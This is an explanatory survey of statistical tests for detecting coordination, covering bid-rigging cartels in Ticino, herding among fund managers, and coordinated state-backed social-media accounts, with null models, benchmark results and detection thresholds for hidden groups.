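Researchers seldom know for certain who colluded, so they can rarely check how many cartels these tests miss. The Swiss canton of Ticino is an exception. From 1999 until early 2005, all the road construction firms there rigged all the contracts under a written agreement that obliged them to meet weekly. At these meetings they chose the winner of each contract and set the winning bid and the cover bids. After the cartel ended, prices fell to 25–30 per cent below the engineers' estimates.

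*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied both tests to 778 bids from the cartel years. Every pair of firms was colluding, so every pair should have failed.

| Pairs of firms that failed at the 5 per cent level | Cartel years (133 pairs) | After the cartel (47 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 15 (11%) | 7 (15%) |
| Exchangeability | 42 (32%) | 4 (9%) |

The independence test did not reject competition for 89 per cent of the pairs, and it flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel had ended than while it was running. Imhof warns that the later sample is small and its estimates imprecise. Even so, a recall of 11 per cent is hardly better than the 5 per cent that would fail by chance. It may also overstate how well the test detects collusion, since 14 of the 15 failures were negative correlations, which contract constants tend to produce. The exchangeability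 test did better but still missed two pairs in three.

This is partly because the cartel's agreement gave priority to firms with free capacity and firms near the site. Analysts use capacity and distance to predict competitive bids too, and the rigged bids rose with distance and workload much as honest bids would. Imhof remarks that the estimated bidding equation looked like that of a competitive market.

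Positive and negative correlations also cancelled each other out. Firms 9 and 15 bid on 62 of the same contracts, and their residuals had a correlation of −0.06, which does not suggest coordination. On 50 of these contracts, both firms submitted cover bids for a third firm, the designated winner, and the correlation was 0.35. On the other 12, one of the two submitted a cover bid for the other, and the correlation was −0.89.

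When Imhof kept only the contracts that one member of the pair had won, 24 of 35 pairs (69 per cent) failed. This apparent improvement is unreliable because the selection itself favours failure. When one of the two firms wins a contract, its residual is likely to be unusually low and the other firm's is not, so the residuals tend to be negatively correlated even among honest bidders. Imhof ran this version only on the cartel years, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

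A cruder method, which used no cost data, did better in Ticino. Imhof also measured how closely the bids on each contract clustered and how far the winning bid was below the rest, and this method flagged 82 per cent of the cartel's contracts as suspicious. But when Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, added three simulated competitive bids to each rigged tender, the share it flagged fell to 15 per cent.

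### Controls that absorb the agreement

In Ticino, the controls may also have removed some of the collusion. Imhof's equation explained 99.95 per cent of the variation in (log) bids with a separate constant for every contract, and 35 per cent without these constants. Most of the difference must come from the size of the jobs, since a large road costs more than a small one. But if the cartel added 30 per cent to every bid on a contract, the constant for that contract would include the increase. The residuals would not show it, because they measure only how the firms' bids on a contract differed from each other.

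Dividing bids by the engineer's estimate, as Bajari and Ye did, carries a similar risk. Ticino's engineers had gradually built the cartel's prices into their estimates, so Imhof decided not to use them. An analyst who used them would have treated part of the overcharge as a cost.

The same thing can happen with factor models, which analysts use when they have no separate measurement of the shock. A factor model estimates the shock from the agents' own behaviour:

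$$y_{it} = a_i + \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}$$

Here $f_t$ is the factor, a movement that many agents share, and $\lambda_i$ is agent $i$'s sensitivity to it. In the simplest case, every agent is equally sensitive, and the analyst estimates the factor by averaging over all the agents. The average contains everything they share, whether it came from the wholesale market or from coordination over the phone.

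Factor adjustment can expose an agreement among a small group but tends to hide one among a large group. Suppose 20 petrol stations face a common shock with variance 1, an agreement among some or all of them has variance 0.5, and each station's remaining residual has variance 0.5. If all 20 take part, subtracting the average removes the agreement along with the shock. The remaining correlation is about −0.05, so the test doesn't detect the agreement. If only 5 take part, subtracting the average removes only a quarter of the agreement from their residuals. The correlation is then about 0.34 between any two members and about 0.01 between any two outsiders.

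The analyst could instead estimate the shock from agents who cannot belong to the group, such as stations in a distant town. That works only if the same shock reaches both towns and the agreement has not affected the comparison stations. Wallimann and colleagues point out that firms outside a cartel may raise their own bids because the cartel's bids are high. The outsiders' prices would then partly reflect the collusion too.

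Adding controls therefore lowers the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of subtracting the coordination itself. When studying one town's petrol stations, a wholesale price set on a world market is a fairly safe control. The average behaviour of the suspected stations is a poor control because subtracting it can also remove the effect of any coordination among them.

Colluders who know the tests can also pass them on purpose. In an example from Bajari and Ye, every firm submits 1.1 times its competitive bid. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, and the buyer pays 10 per cent too much. Bajari and Ye knew of no actual cartel that had done this. Comparing firms with each other can still expose less careful colluders. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidders who coordinate through a shared random signal. A test based on one bidder's history flags them no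 more often than honest bidders, but a pairwise test on the same data catches them essentially every time.

*Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion* (Schurter, 2023) shows that a partial cartel can pass tests of independence and exchangeability at no cost to itself by choosing its losing bids carefully. Suppose the highest bid wins and two of the three bidders collude. A colluder who values the object at 0.6 bids 0.3, as would an honest bidder who values it at 0.5. The full distribution of bids is the same with colluders as with honest bidders, so these tests flag colluders exactly as often as they flag honest firms.

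Schurter's solution is to examine how bids respond when competition changes. Suppose a fourth bidder arrives for reasons unrelated to what the others think the object is worth. The colluder now bids 0.4. An analyst who assumes honest bidding would infer a value of 0.56, up from 0.5, although the new arrival cannot have made the object more valuable to anyone else. An honest bidder's inferred value would have stayed the same. Schurter used variation in the seller's minimum price to apply this test to timber auctions in British Columbia, concluded that four of the most active firms were not bidding competitively, and estimated that this cost the seller 6.6 per cent of revenue at a typical auction. The method needs changes in competition that are unrelated to the timber's value. If the minimum price was higher for timber that was better in ways the data did not record, honest firms would fail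 the test because the analyst could not control for that quality.

### Herding among investors

Stock market researchers face the same task with less information, because they rarely know what an investor's trade ought to have been. Their standard tool comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. It measures herding, the tendency of investors to buy or sell the same stocks at the same time. For one stock in one quarter, the measure is

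$$H = \left| \frac{B}{B+S} - p \right| - AF$$

where $B$ is the number of money managers who increased their holding of the stock and $S$ is the number who reduced it. The term $p$ is the share of buyers among all the managers' trades in that quarter, across all stocks. Subtracting it removes any shock that made managers buy or sell stocks in general. The adjustment factor $AF$ is the average gap between $B/(B+S)$ and $p$ that would arise by chance if each manager decided independently and bought with probability $p$.

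Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and 7 out of 10 active managers bought a stock. The gap is 0.2, but 10 independent coin tosses produce an average gap of 0.123, so $H$ is about 0.08. If 70 out of 100 managers had bought, chance would account for only 0.04 of the gap, and $H$ would be 0.16.

Lakonishok and colleagues applied this measure to 341 managers of US pension fund money between 1985 and 1989. The mean of $H$ was 0.027, so in an average stock about 53 per cent of managers traded in one direction and 47 per cent in the other. The median was only 0.001. Herding was stronger in the smallest stocks (0.061) than in the largest (0.016), where the managers did most of their trading. The researchers had expected more herding, since these managers competed for the same clients and the same service evaluated them.

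A high value could have arisen even if the managers were not copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, distinguish spurious herding from intentional herding. Herding is spurious when investors with similar information independently make similar decisions, for instance by selling shares after interest rates rise. It is intentional when an investor changes a decision after seeing what others did. In their example of intentional herding, 20 of 100 investors privately think an emerging market is worth entering and 80 do not. If a few of the 20 happen to invest first, some of the 80 may take this as good news and follow. Soon most of the 100 have made an investment that they would have rejected if they had pooled their knowledge.

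$H$ cannot show why managers trade alike. Seven managers out of ten may have bought a stock because they read the same earnings report, because they followed an admired colleague, or because they had agreed to push up the price, and $H$ is 0.08 in each case. Lakonishok and colleagues suggest that $H$ may be higher for small stocks because managers watch each other more where public information is scarce, or because they are all selling small losers to avoid embarrassment in front of clients. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may even be impossible to tell spurious from intentional herding, because so many things affect an investment decision. They add that managers can hardly copy each other's trades in single stocks within a quarter, because they seldom learn of them in time. That would make most of the herding at this level spurious, but the conclusion comes from what managers can observe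 rather than from $H$.

A low value does not rule out coordination either. $H$ counts managers but does not measure how much each one traded or whether the same managers move together quarter after quarter. Two groups that each act in unison can also cancel out if one sells to the other.

*Measuring Mutual Fund Herding* (Frey, Herbst and Walter, 2014) and *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022) both show that the measure is also biased, and in Jurkatis's simulations it understates herding. To illustrate the size of the bias, suppose managers buy half of the stocks with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4, so the true gap is always 0.1. The average of $H$ is only about 0.024 with 10 active managers per stock, close to what Lakonishok and colleagues found, and about 0.06 with 100. The adjustment factor subtracts the chance variation that would occur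 without herding, which is too much when there is a true gap.

The adjustment factor is based on a null model, a description of how agents would behave without coordination. This model assumes that managers decide independently whether to buy or sell, with the same probability of buying for every manager and every stock in a given quarter. A profit warning from a single company is enough to violate that assumption, even if no manager knows what the others are doing.

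## Building a reference for uncoordinated online activity

The null model behind the herding measure treats everyone alike. That would work badly on a social network, where some accounts post hundreds of times a day and some posts reach millions of people. Two fans of the same singer who are online all day will share many of the same items even if they have never heard of each other. A null model for online accounts has to predict how much overlap would occur without coordination.

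### Linking accounts that act alike

Most detection methods build a coordination network, which links accounts that did the same thing, such as reposting the same post or using the same hashtag. Linked accounts need not follow or mention each other, so the network can connect members of a campaign who avoid visible contact. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method. The analyst lists which account shared which item, computes a similarity for every pair of accounts, deletes the weak links, and treats the groups that are still connected as possibly coordinated.

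They tried this on 11,669 Twitter accounts that had posted about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war. They kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of links and found one group spreading messages in favour of the organisation and another spreading messages against it. But a rule like this keeps some links even when nobody coordinated, because every dataset has a strongest 0.5 per cent. Dozens of other studies set a minimum similarity instead. Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field still lacks well-defined null models, without which it is hard to tell whether such a minimum is too low.

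Pacheco and colleagues knew that unrelated accounts can appear linked because they share popular memes or use the share buttons on news sites, which produce identical messages. In another case study they tried to avoid this by linking only accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day, which independent users seemed unlikely to do. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent a message to President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The users presumably chose the app because they wanted stricter gun laws, so a common shock and shared software could account for the identical sequences.

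Many analysts also require the two accounts to act within a short time of each other. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, varied this time window from 10 seconds to a day in data on 14 known information operations, which are covert campaigns, often run by a state, to influence public discussion. With short windows, groups made up mostly of an operation's accounts usually contained few other accounts. Such groups appeared in more than 80 per cent of the short windows for the operations from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and from Ghana and Nigeria, but in almost none for the Armenian operation. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but also drew in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content. For one Chinese operation, the average number of groups per window rose from 2.9 at 10 seconds to 576 at one day.

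### Shuffling who shared what

Pacheco and colleagues suggested that future work could shuffle the data to find out which links would arise by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, developed this into a full method. They start with a table that has a row for each account and a column for each item, where $c_{aj}$ is the number of times account $a$ used item $j$. Reposted posts, hashtags and web links each get their own table. Since sharing a rare item is more revealing than sharing a popular one, they weight each count:

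$$x_{aj} = c_{aj} \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of accounts and $n_j$ is the number that used the item. The similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their rows of weighted counts:

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj} x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

The similarity between two accounts is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1, and one that only 10 used has a weight of 4.6. If two accounts each use one hashtag of each kind, their similarity is 0.05 when they share only the popular one and 0.95 when they share only the rare one.

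Even with this weighting, busy accounts look similar by chance. An account that picks 500 hashtags at random from those in circulation will use them in roughly the same proportions as everyone else combined, so any two such accounts resemble each other. In data on a Cuban operation, random pairs with 10 hashtag uses each had a median similarity of about 0.2, but with 500 uses each the median was above 0.9. A fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag more than half of the busy pairs even if every account chose hashtags at random.

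To find out what similarity to expect, imagine every use of a hashtag as a line in a long list, with the account in the first column and the hashtag in the second. Silva and colleagues hold the first column fixed and shuffle the second. Every account is then exactly as active as before and every hashtag exactly as popular, but chance alone decides who used what. Repeating the full shuffle for every comparison would take too long, so they approximate it by drawing 100,000 random pairs for each combination of activity levels. If $\beta_{ab}$ of these random pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, its p-value is

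$$p_{ab} = \frac{1 + \beta_{ab}}{1 + 100{,}000}$$

Two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data had a similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so this much similarity would be rare by chance. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, so its accounts were less alike than most random pairs of equally active accounts.

One small p-value does not prove much, because the method tests so many pairs. In a sample of about 800,000 linked pairs from the Cuban data, around 8,000 would have p-values below 0.01 by chance if the null model were exactly right. Silva and colleagues therefore use the p-values to rank accounts by suspicion and make no claim about the error rate for any single pair.

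To rank accounts, they first combine the evidence from reposts, hashtags and links for each pair, either by keeping only the smallest of the three p-values or by multiplying them. Suppose a pair has p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.5, whose product is 0.001. Without coordination, three independent tests would produce a smallest value of 0.04 or lower about 12 per cent of the time, but a product of 0.001 or lower only about 3 per cent of the time. Multiplying can therefore pick up a pair that is mildly suspicious in two respects.

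The last step turns the scores for pairs into a score for each account. Silva and colleagues tried four ways: taking the value for the account's most suspicious partner, multiplying the values for all its partners, counting the partners with a value below 0.05, and measuring how central the account is in the network of such links. They used each with two ways of combining the indicators, which makes eight variants.

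### How the rankings fared on known operations

To test a ranking, researchers need accounts that took part in an operation and others that did not. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, assembled both for 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to state actors. For each campaign, they searched for other accounts that had used the same hashtags as the campaign's accounts on the same date. They found about 303,000 of these control accounts and collected up to 100 posts from each.

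Silva and colleagues used nine of these datasets, with about 152,000 accounts. The variant that multiplied at both steps did best, with an average AUROC of about 0.75. The table gives its results and the range over all eight variants.

| Operation | Operation accounts tested | Control accounts tested | AUROC, best variant on average | Range over eight variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.83–1.00 |
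| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 0.64–0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 0.55–0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 0.52–0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.22–0.56 |

On Iran 6, six of the eight variants did worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.34 means a random control account looked more suspicious than a random member of the operation about two times in three. One possible reason is that the null model ignores topics and communities. It shuffles items as if everyone were equally likely to be interested in them, so supporters of one football club will have more items in common than it predicts. Some of the control accounts may also have been coordinating. Seckin and colleagues warn that a popular hashtag such as #crypto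 can bring in spammers who work together but are not labelled as part of an information operation.

The method also cannot assess many accounts. An account needs at least 10 posts of the relevant kind and 10 different items, each used by at least 10 accounts. About half of the operations' accounts and fewer than 4 per cent of the control accounts met these conditions for at least one indicator. The AUROC describes only the accounts that remained. In the China 1 dataset, the filters removed 575 of the operation's 699 accounts before the ranking.

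Multiplying the p-values for all of an account's partners can also bring back the bias against busy accounts that the shuffle was meant to remove, because each additional partner can only lower the product. An account that shares something with 100 others, each with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5, gets a product below $10^{-30}$. An account with two partners at 0.001 each gets $10^{-6}$ and ranks as much less suspicious. Counting only partners with p-values below 0.05 gave similar results, but a busy account will probably have more of those by chance too. The operations' accounts had more posts in these datasets than the control accounts, largely because Seckin and colleagues had the operations' full histories. Some of the average of 0.75 may therefore reflect how active the accounts were.

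### Four ways to explain similar timing

The shuffle also leaves out timing, so two accounts that reposted the same ten posts within seconds of each other get the same similarity as two that reposted them months apart. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, take the shared items as given and test only the timing. For each item that two accounts have both acted on, they measure the average wait between an action by one account and the next action by the other. They then redraw the timestamps at random 100 times and count how often the wait is at least as short, which gives a p-value for that item. They combine the p-values across the pair's shared items using a standard method based on their product.

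The result depends on how they redraw the times. Suppose two accounts repost the same news story at 8.02 and 8.04 one morning. How likely is a gap of two minutes or less if the accounts are independent? Iannucci and colleagues compare four null models, and with some invented circumstances the answers range from almost impossible to quite likely:

- **Uniform over the type of action.** The times can fall anywhere between the first and last repost in the whole dataset. This attributes to chance only what follows from everyone reposting during the same overall period. If the data cover a year, a gap this short has a probability of about 1 in 130,000.
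- **Uniform over the account's active period.** The times can fall anywhere between each account's own first and last action. Two accounts that existed for the same few weeks are now expected to coincide more often. If both were active for the same 30 days, the probability is about 1 in 11,000.
- **The account's daily rhythm.** Each action keeps its date, and its hour comes from the account's usual pattern for that day of the week. This allows for people who post over breakfast or during office hours. If both accounts post only between 8 and 9 in the morning, the probability is about 7 per cent.
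- **The item's popularity curve.** The times come from the moments at which any account in the data reposted that story. This allows for a rush to share something new. If all the reposts were spread evenly over the ten minutes after publication, the probability is 36 per cent.

A common shock such as breaking news mostly affects the last of these, because it makes many people react to the same item at once. That reaction counts as a sign of coordination under the first two null models, and also under the daily-rhythm model if the news arrives when both accounts are usually online.

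Iannucci and colleagues applied all four to the 26 operations and seven types of action, including replies, mentions and hashtags. They turned each p-value into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages zero if the null model is correct and the accounts are independent. The average for control accounts should therefore be close to zero, which provides a check on calibration. In the table, pairs that never acted on the same item count as zero, which lowers all the averages.

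| Null model | Average score, pairs within an operation | Typical average score, pairs of control accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the type of action | 3.43 | 0.055 |
| Uniform over the account's active period | 2.57 | 0.021 |
| Account's daily rhythm | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| Item's popularity curve | 0.37 | −0.002 |

The null models that explain the control accounts better also remove more of the signal that would reveal the operations. From the first row to the last, the control average falls almost to zero, but the score within the operations also falls, to about a ninth of its original size. The same difficulty arose with bid rigging in Ticino, where a separate constant for each contract could absorb part of the cartel's overcharge.

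The popularity curve hides coordination because it includes the suspects' own activity. If 50 fake accounts repost an obscure article within a minute, most of the recorded reposts fall in that minute, and redrawing from them makes the burst look normal. The problem is extreme in these datasets because they contain only a sample of ordinary users, and many posts and links have just two recorded sharers. If each shared the item once, the redrawn gap is either the same as the real one or zero, so the p-value is always 1. With this null model, half of the combinations of operation and action type showed no measurable signal. Silva and colleagues' shuffle has a milder version of the problem, because the operation's own posts count towards an item's popularity.

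The daily-rhythm model is a reasonable compromise, but it makes quick reactions to new content look suspicious. Control accounts scored slightly above zero in every dataset of replies to a post, reposts of a post or shared links. None of the four null models accounts for both daily rhythms and popular items. Iannucci and colleagues think a joint model could, at the risk of treating even more genuine coordination as normal behaviour.

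How well a null model separates operations from control accounts may be a poor basis for choosing one. The two uniform models do this best, including when the aim is to recover an operation's members, but Iannucci and colleagues suspect that much of their success comes from how the data were collected. The records of an operation's accounts can span years, while those of a control account may cover only a few days. Suppose two accounts share a link an hour apart. Under a uniform null model, the probability of a gap that short is 8 per cent if both accounts' records cover the same single day, but about 1 in 22,000 if they cover the same five years. The accounts look far more coordinated when the records are longer, although their behaviour is the same.

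The labelled operations may also be unusually easy to detect, because they are the ones that Twitter caught. Twitter might have missed a campaign that imitated ordinary daily rhythms, in which case the benchmark would not include it. An analyst who chose a null model for its score on these 26 operations could end up with one that flags many innocent accounts and misses the more careful campaigns.

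### Comparing suspects with ordinary users

Analysts can also use control accounts directly as the reference. They then do not have to model news, daily rhythms or shared interests, because these already affect how the control accounts behave. This comparison changed the conclusion in a dispute over whether states run their information operations together.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, examined reposts, replies, mentions and quotes among accounts that Twitter had linked to different states. They reported deliberate cooperation among thirteen states, with case studies of Cuba and Venezuela and of Russia and Iran. However, they assumed that every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated. The Cuban accounts posted 4.8 million tweets but interacted with other states' operations only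 6,649 times. Most of the interaction between states peaked in late 2017 and 2018, which could reflect a joint effort or news that interested all of them.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, asked whether ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time would show similar links. For reposts and replies, they gave each account a score for its interest in another state:

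$$\text{interest} = \frac{r}{R} \cdot \frac{r}{Q}$$

Here $r$ is the number of times the account reposted or replied to accounts from the other state, $R$ is its total number of reposts or replies, and $Q$ is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. An account with 100 reposts, 10 of them from an operation with 1,000 original posts, scores 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The score allows for both the account's activity and the amount of material it could have reposted. The study also measured five kinds of similarity between accounts from different states: shared reposts, shared links, shared hashtags, similar wording, and a tendency to repost the same sources within 10 seconds.

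Pantè and colleagues then computed the same scores for the two states' control accounts and applied a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether a random score from the operations tends to exceed a random score from the controls. The AUROC measures the same comparison. In totals for whole states, the operations from Egypt and the UAE had seemed closely connected to the one from Qatar, but the tests against the control accounts gave this pair p-values of 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value they list for any potentially coordinated pair of countries is 0.39, so they found no statistical evidence of coordination between states in 197 tests.

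This removes much of the support for the earlier claim, but it does not show that the states acted separately. Six of the thirteen states in the original study, including Serbia, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, are missing from the new one, which needed control data. The test also compares whole groups, so it could miss a few accounts that worked across borders among hundreds that did not. If some control accounts were coordinating, they would raise the reference level and make the operations look more normal.

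### Tracing influence and comparing bursts

Some researchers look for accounts that influence each other, rather than accounts that share the same items. *Using Causality to Infer Coordinated Attacks in Social Media* (Manchanayaka, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) uses convergent cross mapping, a technique from ecology. If one account's activity drives another's, the follower's record should contain traces of the leader's activity. The analyst tries to reconstruct the leader's activity from the follower's record. If the reconstruction improves as the record gets longer, the analyst takes that as a sign of influence. On accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election, the method reached an F1 score of up to 75.3 per cent. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

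The technique is known to be sensitive to regular cycles, and social media activity has a daily one. Manchanayaka and colleagues see no reason to expect such cycles in this activity, which they think follows major events. But major events are common shocks that could make two unconnected accounts predictable from each other. Without a null model that includes both daily rhythms and major events, it is hard to tell how much of the apparent influence is real.

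*Echoes of the hidden* (Somin, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) groups accounts whose gaps between consecutive actions have similar distributions. The method doesn't need shared items or visible links, so it can connect accounts on different platforms. It sorted 57 profiles on Twitter, Telegram and Instagram into 15 known groups better than methods based on links or other timing patterns. In simulations, it beat the link-based methods when fewer than about 70 per cent of an account's links stayed inside its group.

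The profiles in each group belonged to the same organisation, so they may have had similar rhythms because the same staff ran them during the same working hours. Somin and colleagues explain the similar bursts partly by outside events that prompt members of a group to respond. Since all the profiles in this experiment belonged to known groups, the result does not show how often the method would group unconnected people who react to the same news.

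## Searching for a coordinated group of unknown size

Suppose an investigator suspects that five of a town's 20 petrol stations are colluding but does not know which five. The investigator has a test that flags 10 per cent of innocent pairs of stations. Five stations form 10 pairs. If a tip-off had named the five before the investigator looked at the data, the chance of the test flagging at least half of their pairs by accident would be only 0.16 per cent, treating the pairs as independent. Without a tip-off, there are 15,504 possible groups of five, and on average about 25 of them will have at least half their pairs flagged even if nobody is colluding.

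An analyst of online accounts has far more possible groups to search and usually does not know how many accounts to look for. Iannucci and colleagues, who compared the four null models for timing, also worked out when such a search can succeed. They treat it as a planted-submatrix problem, in which a small block of raised values is hidden in a large table of random numbers.

### A hidden block of scores

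The table has a row and a column for every account. The cell for accounts $i$ and $j$ contains the same timing score as in the comparison of null models, $-\ln p_{ij} - 1$, where $p_{ij}$ is the pair's p-value. If the null model is right, the scores of innocent pairs have a variance of 1 as well as a mean of 0. Now suppose that $k$ of the $n$ accounts are coordinating. Their pairs have small p-values more often, so their scores have a higher mean, $\mu$, which is the signal strength. The model assumes that the p-value of a coordinated pair falls below any given $x$ with probability

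$$x^{1/(1+\mu)}$$

If 100 of 10,000 accounts are coordinating with a signal strength of 0.8, only 4,950 of the roughly 50 million pairs of accounts lie inside the group. Flagging every pair with a p-value below 0.01 would catch about 380 of the group's pairs, along with about 500,000 innocent ones. A cut-off of one in a billion would exclude practically all the innocent pairs, but probably every pair in the group too.

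Together, though, the group's scores stand out. They add up to about 3,960, while the total for 100 innocent accounts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 70. An analyst who was given the 100 accounts in advance would see a total 56 standard deviations from zero, but here the analyst has to find them first.

### The scan, sum and spectral tests

The scan test adds up the scores within every possible group of $k$ accounts and takes the highest total. Its threshold has to allow for the luckiest innocent group. The number of possible groups of 100 has 242 digits, and the luckiest innocent one could total about 2,700, so the real group's 3,960 would still stand out. For very large populations, Iannucci and colleagues show that the scan succeeds if

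$$\mu > 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/k)}{k-1}}$$

This is 0.43 in the example, although doing the same calculation exactly for 10,000 accounts gives about 0.55. In theory, an analyst who doesn't know the group's size could run a scan for every size and divide the tolerated false-positive rate among the scans, which would raise the threshold here by only about 1 per cent. In practice, there are too many possible groups for any computer to check.

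The sum test is much faster because it just adds up the whole table. Innocent scores give a total near zero, with a standard deviation of about 7,071 in the example. Iannucci and colleagues put the threshold where the group adds one standard deviation to the total:

$$\mu_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sqrt{2n(n-1)}}{k(k-1)}$$

Another fast method, the spectral test, is based on the table's largest eigenvalue. Roughly speaking, it gives each account a weight and chooses the weights so that high scores fall between heavily weighted accounts. The eigenvalue measures how well the best choice of weights does. Random scores alone give about $2\sqrt{n}$, or 200. A coordinated group raises this figure once its own contribution, $\mu(k-1)$, exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, so the threshold is

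$$\mu_{\text{spec}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

With a signal strength of 2, for instance, the group of 100 would raise the largest eigenvalue from 200 to about 249. The accounts with the largest weights are then the suspects.

There is also a signal strength below which no test is reliable, however much computing time it has:

$$\mu_{\text{IT}} = \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(n/k)}{k-1}},\ \frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{k^2}\right\}$$

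The table gives the values of these formulas for 10,000 accounts.

| Coordinated accounts | No reliable test below | Scan | Spectral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 5.77 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible below the first threshold, easy above the lower of the spectral and sum thresholds, and hard in between. For a group of 100, detection is impossible below about 0.31 and easy above about 1.01. For a group of 500 there is no hard regime, because adding up the table does as well as any test can. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) puts the group size at which the hard regime disappears at about $n^{2/3}$, which is 464 here. Below that size, fast tests need a much stronger signal than an exhaustive search does.

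The names of the regimes are a little too strong. In the impossible regime, the probabilities of a false alarm and of missing the group add up to at least 0.34 for any test, so a test could still do better than guessing. A signal exactly at the sum threshold counts as easy if the group is large, but the sum test's two error probabilities add up to at least 0.62 there. For a group of 100, nobody has proved whether any test works for signals between 0.31 and the scan's threshold.

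### How firm the hard regime is

The hard regime rests partly on an unproved conjecture about the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a network is linked, except that $k$ people are all linked to each other, and the task is to detect or find them. An exhaustive search works once $k$ exceeds about $2\log_2 n$, which is 27 for 10,000 people. But *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that no known fast method works when $k$ is far below $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 for the same network. A fast method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The conjecture, which researchers widely believe, is that no such method exists. However, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI proof refuted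 a different conjecture about hard problems, the exponential-time hypothesis, in October 2026.

Even if the planted clique conjecture is true, a fast test may be able to detect signal strengths below 1.01. Kunisky and Mao find cliques about a third of $\sqrt{n}$ in size, and smaller ones with more computing time. A group of 100 among 10,000 accounts is exactly $\sqrt{n}$, so better methods might detect somewhat weaker signals there too. For groups smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, Iannucci and colleagues use "hard" to mean only that the sum and spectral tests fail.

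### What the thresholds assume

The thresholds depend on several assumptions:

- The scores of different pairs are independent.
- The null model is exactly right for innocent pairs.
- There is one group, and all its pairs have the same signal strength.
- The analyst knows the group's size.
- Every pair has a score.

The pairs' scores cannot be exactly independent, because each account belongs to many pairs. An error in the null model's estimate of when one account tends to post may distort that account's scores with all 9,999 others.

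Small errors in the null model also matter more here than when testing a single pair. With the daily-rhythm null model, control accounts typically had an average score of 0.005 instead of zero. If all 50 million pairs in the example had that average, the sum of the table would be about 250,000 even without coordination, which is 35 standard deviations above zero. The spectral test would tolerate an error of this size. But with the null model based only on each account's active period, the typical control average was 0.021. An error that large would raise the largest eigenvalue to about 258, which is higher than a group of 100 with a signal strength of 2 would raise it.

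Real campaigns may also involve several teams that work differently. Oren-Loberman, Jerbi and colleagues (2026), in *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection*, derive limits on detecting several hidden blocks with uneven signals. Their model still assumes that the background scores are independent and have a known distribution, so it does not cover cases where the null model is wrong.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

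A group that coordinates in several ways should be easier to detect. Suppose each pair has separate, independent scores for $M$ types of action, such as reposts, hashtags and links. Their sum has variance $M$ for innocent pairs and mean $M\mu$ for coordinated pairs. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{M}$ brings the variance back to 1 and makes the mean $\sqrt{M}\mu$, so every threshold on $\mu$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. With seven types of action, the spectral threshold for the group of 100 would fall from 1.01 to 0.38.

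The gain from combining types of action was smaller in the 26 information operations that Iannucci and colleagues studied. The calculation requires every pair to have a score for every type of action, but in a typical operation, pairs had scores for an average of only 1.34 of the seven types. Different members of an operation also used different types of action. Combining the types can then weaken the evidence. If a group has a signal of 1.5 in its reposts and none in the other six types, the combined signal is only 0.57.

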